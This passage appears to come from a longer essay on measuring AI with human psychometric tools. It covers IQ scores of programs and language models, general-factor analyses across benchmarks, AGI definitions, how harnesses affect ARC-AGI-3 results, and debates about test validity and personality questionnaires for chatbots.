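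The program's average IQ over 12 tests was 96. On eight tests from a book by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, it scored between 95 and 112.5, but on two others it scored 59 and 60. It did well on tests that emphasised mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language.

In 2011, after IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. They had no doubt that experts could find questions the 960-line program would fail, but argued that the experts would have to replace these questions whenever programs improved. The resulting test would resemble a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It would distinguish people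 from current machines without measuring intelligence.

They also pointed out that machines have no norm group. A machine could be programmed to behave in any way a computer can, so there is no average machine. Test designers usually infer how difficult a question is from how many people get it right, but a programmer could write a machine that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones. We also can't assume that the best indicators of g in people are good indicators for machines. Completing a series is closely related to g in people, yet a simple program can do it. People can read distorted letters with hardly any thought, but computers at the time struggled with the task.

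Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to derive a question's difficulty mathematically, roughly from the length of the shortest program that generates its answer. However, a simple program scored slightly better than people on an early test of this kind.

Part of this argument is weaker for language models. The 2003 program relied on two tricks, but a language model can attempt almost any question posed in words, so a high score is less likely to come from a narrow trick. The lack of a norm group is still just as much of a problem.

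### IQ tests given to language models

The website Tracking AI regularly publishes IQ scores for chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a public test from Mensa Norway but 116 on the site's own unpublished test, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one person in 120 has an IQ of at least 136, and about one in seven scores at least 116. The gap could exist because o3 was trained on the public questions or because the unpublished test is harder. Giving both tests to the same people would help distinguish these explanations.

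Scores can also depend on whether the questions come as text or as images. In *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues gave 18 models a 14-section test and estimated an IQ of about 125 for text questions, with lower results for images. Scores also varied by type of reasoning. GPT-4 got 79% of the verbal questions right but only 53% of the numerical ones.

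The most informative study uses the Wechsler scale, which psychologists give to patients in person. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted it for six models and had clinical psychologists score the answers. They left out the tasks that require hands, such as arranging blocks. Each part of the test has its own score on the IQ scale:

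| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

People almost never have a profile like this. If verbal and perceptual scores correlate at 0.6 in people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 13 points, and GPT-4 Turbo's 86-point gap is more than six times that. The average of its three scores is 112, which would suggest a fairly bright person who is good at most things, but no part of the test gave a score close to 112.

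Even a high score may not mean what it does in people. In one working memory task, the psychologist reads out a series of digits and the person repeats them from memory. A model can refer back to the digits in its prompt while it answers, much like a person copying from a sheet of paper, and the test's norms don't apply to people who take it that way.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote 428 new questions, which the models could not have seen in training, and gave them to six successive Gemini models. One set of 39 algebra problems came in two formats. In an easy problem, three triangles balance three crosses on a scale, and the model has to work out what will balance one triangle. The model either read a description of the scales or saw a picture of them, then chose from five answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

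| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.2 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.5 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.2 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 97.4 |

The format mattered a lot for the older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved most of the problems when they were presented as text but did little better than guessing when they were presented as pictures, although the mathematics was the same. A test in only one format would have misrepresented its ability to reason about quantities.

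Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of the 39 problems in both formats when Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested it, which doesn't fit well with their suspicion of a fundamental limit in the models' architecture. Harder problems might still reveal a difference between the formats. Progress was slower on another visual task, noticing what is missing from a picture, where accuracy rose from 53% for the first model to 80% for the last.

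### A general factor in models

We could avoid the human norm group by comparing models with each other. Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in the results of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. They started with 3,862 models from a public database and removed those too similar to others.

All the tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the study's last analysis, a larger share than in people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) had earlier applied factor analysis to 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56, according to the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

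The higher correlations do not necessarily mean that ability is more general in models than in people. Ilić and Gignac consider two other explanations. The tests for models were longer and therefore more reliable, and all of them used text, whereas human test batteries also include spatial tasks. They conclude that neither accounts for the whole difference, but the two together might. Random error lowers a correlation, and we can estimate what it would be without error:

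corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Correcting for a typical reliability of 0.97 raises the models' average correlation from 0.73 to 0.75. In people, the verbal parts of the Wechsler scale correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, and Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of such tests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for a reliability of 0.80 raises the human correlations to between 0.69 and 0.75. People and models may therefore be much more alike on tests that use only words than they appear from the raw figures.

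The sample of models also affects how strongly test scores correlate. If we gave tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles to people aged 3 to 30 and ignored their ages, the scores would correlate very strongly, because older children do better on all of them. This is one reason IQ tests have a norm group for each age. The studies of models have no equivalent adjustment, so they compare small models with little training to large ones with a lot.

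A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's score on each test is s + u, where s depends on the scale of its training and u is specific to the test. The correlation between any two tests is

variance of s / (variance of s + variance of u)

If scale of training contributes a variance of 3 to each test score and independent factors specific to each test contribute 1, every correlation between tests is 0.75, close to the observed average. Among models with the same scale of training, every correlation would be zero. Shared training text could have a similar effect, since a model trained on more of the same web pages learns more about history, law and arithmetic at once.

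Ilić and Gignac had data on only one aspect of scale, the number of parameters, which correlated at 0.54 with the general factor and by their estimate explained about a quarter of its variation. The gains were largest up to about 10 billion parameters. They did not know the amount or quality of the training text for most of the models, so it is unclear how much of the factor would remain among models with similar training.

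Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, may also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the largest component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks, but across only 19 models. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a harder test of general knowledge that was not among the five. The size of a general factor depends on which tests researchers include.

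Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. In the definition they discuss, intelligence is the capacity to solve new problems, and achievement is what someone can do after instruction or practice. Suppose one student solves an unfamiliar problem, and another solves it after practising fifty of the same type. They may get the same mark, but only the first student's mark is evidence of being able to solve a different type of problem. Language models have been trained on an enormous amount of text, and researchers rarely know what it contained. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence".

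### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that each model has a single ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the expected share of correct answers is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. If a is 0.1 and D is 150, a model with an ability of 150 should get 50% and one with an ability of 160 should get 73%. The advantage over a simple average is that models need not have taken the same tests. A weak result on a hard benchmark can indicate the same ability as a strong result on an easy one.

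On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. The scores compare models with each other and do not rank them against people, even though they look like IQs. Astra's score is therefore not equivalent to a human IQ of 167, which about one person in 250,000 has.

The index also differs from Ilić and Gignac's factor because it assumes a single ability, whereas they checked how well a general factor explained the results. The assumption matters little if scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. But a model that improved only at programming would get a higher score if the index included enough programming tests, and readers could not tell from that score that everything else had stayed the same.

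### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks, but researchers disagree about what would count. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The theory places general ability at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as short-term memory and visual processing below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom.

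Hendrycks and colleagues adapt human tests for ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points. They count a system that scores 100% as an AGI. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. The published scores stop at GPT-5, so they don't cover any model from 2026.

A total score can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth, long-term memory, would score 90%, although it could not learn a new job the way a person does. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the total. A simple way to penalise gaps would be to multiply the ten results and take the tenth root. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, because each has no points for at least one ability. That seems too harsh, and it hides the large improvement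 between the two models. Any single score depends on a decision about how far one ability can compensate for another.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the evidence for the human theory can't establish that the adapted tests measure the same property in machines, or that a score means the same thing for systems with different architectures. It adds that although the theory has an independent origin, the choice of weights and tests does not, so researchers who use the definition should disclose and justify these choices.

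Ilić and Gignac's results partly support this objection. They expected their 12 tests to fall into four of the broad abilities in the human theory, with a general factor above them, but that model did not produce an interpretable solution. They found a general factor and only one group of tests, which combined knowledge with reading. Their tests covered a narrow range, so the human abilities might still appear in a broader set, but researchers shouldn't assume that the ten categories apply to machines.

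### The same model under two sets of conditions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also asks whether results are comparable when memory, tools and prompts differ. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much these conditions can matter. Its games are unfamiliar and have no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, but people can solve all of them.

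In September 2026, the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model chooses what to write in its notes and can carry those notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

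| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning turned off on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning on the Standard one. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled the model's score.

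Comparing scores across the two conditions is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made this comparison in its own coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points rather than 92, which is still a very large improvement.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness is better for finding out what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both results. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

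Comparing models with people is harder still. The human participants had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, while the Standard harness gives the model notes but no such memory. The Provider Adapter harness restores something like that memory, but nobody knows how closely a model's stored reasoning corresponds to what a person remembers between moves.

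## The dispute over using human tests on machines

Researchers can agree on a model's test scores and still disagree about whether the test was valid, because psychologists have never settled what validity is.

### Two accounts of validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A bathroom scale is valid for weight because people have weight and a heavier person presses the spring further down. Correlations with other tests can't replace either condition.

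In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) treats validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores and the actions based on it. The same test can therefore support one use but not another. In *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Hood (2009) contrasts Messick, who attributes validity to inferences, with Borsboom and colleagues, who attribute it to measuring instruments.

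Suppose a model averages 4.3 out of 5 on an agreeableness questionnaire, and a company advertises it as agreeable. On Borsboom's account, the company has to show that the model has a property that deserves this name and that this property causes the answers. Steering could provide part of the evidence. If pushing the model's activations in one direction raised the score and also made its replies in unrelated conversations more considerate, that would be causal evidence of a kind psychologists can rarely get from people. But the direction might represent only what agreeable characters tend to say.

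In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues add that a statistical model of differences between people does not support causal claims about one person unless it also represents what happens within that person. So even if more agreeable chatbots score higher on a test, making one chatbot more agreeable might not raise its score. A developer adjusting a single model therefore needs evidence about changes within that model, rather than the comparisons between chatbots that someone choosing one would need.

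On Messick's account, the company first has to say what it means, for instance that the model will treat complaining customers considerately. Messick distinguishes six aspects of validity. Applied to this claim, they might require the following:

| Aspect | What the company would check |
|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the ways in which a chatbot can be considerate or rude |
| Substantive | The answers depend on what the items say, not on the order of the options |
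| Structural | The model rejects "I am rude" as firmly as it accepts "I am kind" |
| Generalizability | The score stays the same in other wordings, languages and longer conversations |
| External | Models with higher scores treat customers more considerately |
| Consequential | Relying on the score does no harm, for example by favouring models that agree with customers who are wrong |

Messick does not require any particular kind of evidence, but if one kind is missing, the rest of the argument has to be strong enough to make up for it.

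The two accounts can lead to different conclusions. Suppose more post-training makes models more polite to customers and more likely to describe themselves as kind. The questionnaire would then predict politeness, and a company could reasonably use it to choose a chatbot. But if no disposition to be agreeable caused the answers, the test would not be valid for agreeableness in Borsboom's sense. It might be a valid but indirect measure of the amount of post-training.

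### The argument against human tests

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, start from Borsboom's definition. They compare giving a personality test to a language model with attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

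1. Psychologists calibrate a human test on a sample of people, and the scores get their meaning from that calibration.
2. Language models do not belong to the population that the sample came from.
3. A test keeps its meaning in a new population only if measurement invariance holds.
4. Nobody has shown that it holds for language models, and the checks so far suggest that it does not.
5. Interpreting a model's score as strong evidence of a human-like trait is therefore an "ontological error": it credits the model with a property that may not exist in it.

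They conclude that researchers should develop tests for AI systems or recalibrate the existing ones.

The point about calibration is most convincing for traits that nobody can observe directly. Sühr and colleagues suggest that if sixth-graders took a university mathematics exam, their scores might mostly reflect how well they could use a phone without being caught. Calibration is essential when a score is supposed to indicate something beyond the task itself, but some conclusions need little of it. If a model correctly adds 500 pairs of numbers it has never seen, we can conclude, without comparing it to anyone, that it can add such numbers.

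Models are not members of the human population, but this shows only that researchers need new evidence of validity, as psychologists do when they translate a test for use in another country.

Comparing models with people requires measurement invariance between them, meaning that the test measures the same trait in the same way in both, but comparing models with each other does not. Chatbots could differ along a dimension with no human counterpart, and a questionnaire that happened to measure it could still rank them correctly. A lack of invariance is therefore a stronger objection to "this model is more agreeable than most people" than to "this model is more agreeable than that one".

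Sühr and colleagues reply that invariance can fail between models too. The knowledge test MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If further training raised a model's accuracy in law by 10 percentage points and lowered it in chemistry by 20, its average over these questions would rise by 5.6 points, but calling this an increase in general intelligence would be odd.

To show that invariance fails for personality tests, researchers gave GPT-4 the same 60-item questionnaire 100 times and treated each run as a respondent. In people, the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explains 36% of the variance in the answers. In GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so it explained about 6%. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the items.

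This is weak evidence by itself. If one person took the test 100 times in a week, we would not expect their answers to show the five factors either, because the factors describe how people differ from each other. The studies of 56 and 244 different models give stronger support for the premise, since they also failed to find a human-like structure. They do not show that invariance fails for every kind of human test.

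The premises do not fully support the charge of an ontological error. The comparison with the robot arm works because we know that the arm has no pulse, but Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that language models lack a personality. They have shown only that researchers inferred a trait without enough evidence. More evidence could correct that mistake, whereas further readings from the robot arm could never establish that it has a pulse.

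They also argue from the definition of personality. Psychologists define it by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and nobody has shown that models feel anything. Researchers can test models for personality if a pattern of behaviour is enough to count as one, but a questionnaire can't settle whether models have one if feelings are essential.

Sühr and colleagues' advice on how to test such claims does not depend on the ontological charge. Borrowing a phrase from Meehl, they want experiments that put a theory in "grave danger" of refutation. Researchers sometimes infer a human-like personality from human-like average scores, but random answers can produce similar scores. On the questionnaire that Sühr and colleagues use as an example, the human averages range from 2.89 for negative emotionality to 3.66 for agreeableness, and each trait has 12 items with answers from 1 to 5.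 A program that answers at random has an expected score of 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.41, and would score within half a point of the human average for negative emotionality about three times in four.

### Three replies

Some researchers think that human tests can be validated again with models as respondents. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *AI Psychometrics*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a survey of 13 statements about product recommendations on Amazon, such as whether they make shopping more enjoyable. To vary the answers, the researchers began each survey with a random question and a random answer, and the model then gave the most probable answer to each remaining question based on the answers so far. The results generally met the usual criteria for validity, except that Llama 2's answers fell short on convergent validity, the agreement between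 measures that should be related.

However, these respondents differed because their first answers were random. A model that starts with "strongly agree" and stays consistent will give positive answers to similar questions, so the correlations mainly show that it has learned which opinions go together. On Borsboom's account, the survey did not measure an attitude to shopping that the model already had. On Messick's account, the answers might still support a different use, such as predicting how people's answers to a new survey will correlate.

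Another reply is that a score can summarise behaviour without implying a human-like mind. Messick applies his principles to scores for groups, objects and institutions as well as people, and gives school dropout rates as an example. A dropout rate describes a school without implying that the school has intentions. Calling a model "agreeable" could similarly mean only that it gives considerate replies in most situations.

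Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, defend psychological vocabulary on similar grounds. They contrast "thin" descriptions, which mention only a network's internal representations, with "thick" ones, which add psychological terms. They argue that mental terms don't correspond to specific sets of neurons in people either, but still help explain what people do.

This is a good defence of using such words, as long as they let us predict something new. If "agreeable" only restates a model's questionnaire answers, it explains nothing, and those answers have mostly been poor predictors of behaviour in other conversations. Psychological terms can also give the public false expectations of what a machine can do, as Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge. Sühr and colleagues worry that reports of models passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust. They mention three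 lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI, but give no evidence that the lawyers had relied on exam results.

The third reply separates experiments from questionnaires. Hagendorff and colleagues themselves doubt self-reports and prefer experiments in which a model should behave differently depending on whether it has a certain ability or representation. An anchoring experiment compares the same model's answers to two versions of a question, so it needs no human norm group. If an irrelevant number changes the answer, the experiment has shown an effect on the model's answers, whatever the cause. The argument of Sühr and colleagues hardly affects this conclusion, but it becomes relevant if the researcher also claims that the model shares a human trait or mechanism.

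Hagendorff and colleagues recommend asking two questions before concluding that a model has or lacks an ability. The first is whether something else, such as the position of an answer option, could have produced the behaviour. The second is whether a failure shows that the ability is missing. People make mistakes in sums they know how to do, and a model may likewise fail because of how the prompt presents a problem.

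Han and colleagues add that many psychological tasks depend on assumptions and cultural context that do not fully apply to machines. For example, a gambling task assumes that the participant wants the money. They recommend combining experiments with studies of a model's internals, which could show whether an apparently cautious choice came from comparing the payoffs.

### Who the respondent is

A model's parameters, or weights, never answer a questionnaire on their own, because the program always runs them on a particular prompt. The respondent could be the weights, the default persona, a persona set by a prompt, or a single conversation. Sühr and colleagues think that researchers should justify their choice in advance rather than improvise it. Here are invented agreeableness ratings of what two models wrote, averaged over many conversations:

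| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Prompted to be a blunt critic | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Prompted to be a patient tutor | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Model A is more agreeable if the respondent is the default persona, but model B is far more agreeable if the respondent is the blunt critic. The first comparison is the right one for someone who will use the models with their default personas. Meyer and colleagues tested default personas for a similar reason, although they say that what counts as an individual model remains an open question. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend treating self-report results only as properties of a model with a particular system prompt.

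If the respondent is the weights, B seems more agreeable on average, but the average depends on which prompts the researcher includes and how much each one counts. Suppose the default persona handles 90% of conversations and the blunt critic 10%. A then scores higher again, by 4.05 to 3.96. Unlike a country's population, the set of possible prompts has no clear boundary, so a researcher needs a reason for counting some prompts more than others, such as how often people use them. B's ratings also change less between prompts, which makes it easier to attribute agreeableness to the weights. A's ratings may change more simply because A is better at following instructions about character, as we would expect on the role-play view.

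If we treat a single conversation as the respondent, we answer a narrower question. If A's rating falls to 2.9 after an hour of insults, the rating may be accurate for that conversation. We would need many such conversations to know whether insults usually have this effect, and even then we would learn little about how A treats polite users.

### Proposals for better measurement

The simplest improvement is to use equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items. Writing good reverse-keyed items takes work, so Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half of the items instead. If 5 means "strongly agree" on some items and "strongly disagree" on others, a preference for high numbers should cancel out. They have not tested this. It would probably not remove a tendency to agree, because a model with that tendency would choose "agree" wherever it appeared on the scale.

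Balancing a test can remove false consistency, but the answers would still have to agree with each other and predict behaviour to show that a model has a trait. On Meyer and colleagues' balanced tests, the answers mostly did not agree with each other.

Researchers can also estimate a model's bias with an equation and subtract it, which lets them reanalyse existing data if the test has items of both kinds. But the correction may not carry over to other tests. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within questionnaires or within behavioural tasks than between the two. On average, it was also larger on measures of risk-taking (0.51) than on personality scales (0.30). Before using a correction, researchers would need to show that the bias estimated on one set of items predicts the bias on items they had set aside.

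In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff avoid questionnaires and instead have each model rate words on 14 qualities, five times for each quality, so that they can separate a model's own tendency in rating a word from random variation. In simulated data without such individual tendencies, apparent individuality accounted for less than 0.033% of the variance, far below its share in the real data. A model's deviations on 13 of the qualities also predicted its deviations on the remaining one 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as other models' deviations did, on average.

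Their equation treats bias as a constant, so it does not correct for a tendency to use the ends of the scale. Suppose the average rating is 5, and models rate one word 7 and another 3 on average. A model that exaggerates these differences might rate them 8 and 2. Its average is still 5, so its measured bias is zero, and the extra point in each direction counts as individuality. Exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole result, because other models' deviations would then predict a model's ratings about as well as its own deviations do. But it could explain part of the 16.9% of variance that the analysis attributes to individuality.

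The study also used only one wording of each rating task, so some of the individuality may be a reaction to that wording. Repeating the ratings with several wordings would show how much of it remains. The differences might also disappear when the words appear in context. Researchers could test whether the differences predict other behaviour by checking, for example, whether a model that rates "knife" as unusually exciting also writes more dramatic stories about knives.

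Sühr and colleagues would prefer tests of attributes on which AI systems demonstrably differ, because human attributes such as anxiety may be meaningless for a model. Writing items specifically for chatbots is not enough, since Contreras's questionnaire had such items but did not predict most of the habits they asked about. Developers would have to say who the respondent is and which models the test is for, and show that it works the same way across those models. Choosing a representative sample of models is difficult because many of the roughly 4,500 on a public leaderboard that Sühr and colleagues cite come from a few pretrained ones.

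Researchers can also test cause and effect directly in AI systems. They could train one copy of a model to give more cautious medical advice and another copy on an equal amount of unrelated text. A valid test of caution should give the first copy a higher score, and that copy should also be more cautious in conversations that resemble neither the test nor the training examples. If both copies' scores rose equally, the test would be responding to something other than caution. This experiment would address Borsboom's demand for a causal connection, but Messick would also want evidence from the setting where people plan to use the scores.

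Validation of this kind can take a long time. Psychologists began proposing in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and they needed decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but distinct. Developers often replace a language model within a year or two, so researchers would have to repeat the validation for each generation or find a test that remains valid from one to the next. Sühr and colleagues leave open how to do this.
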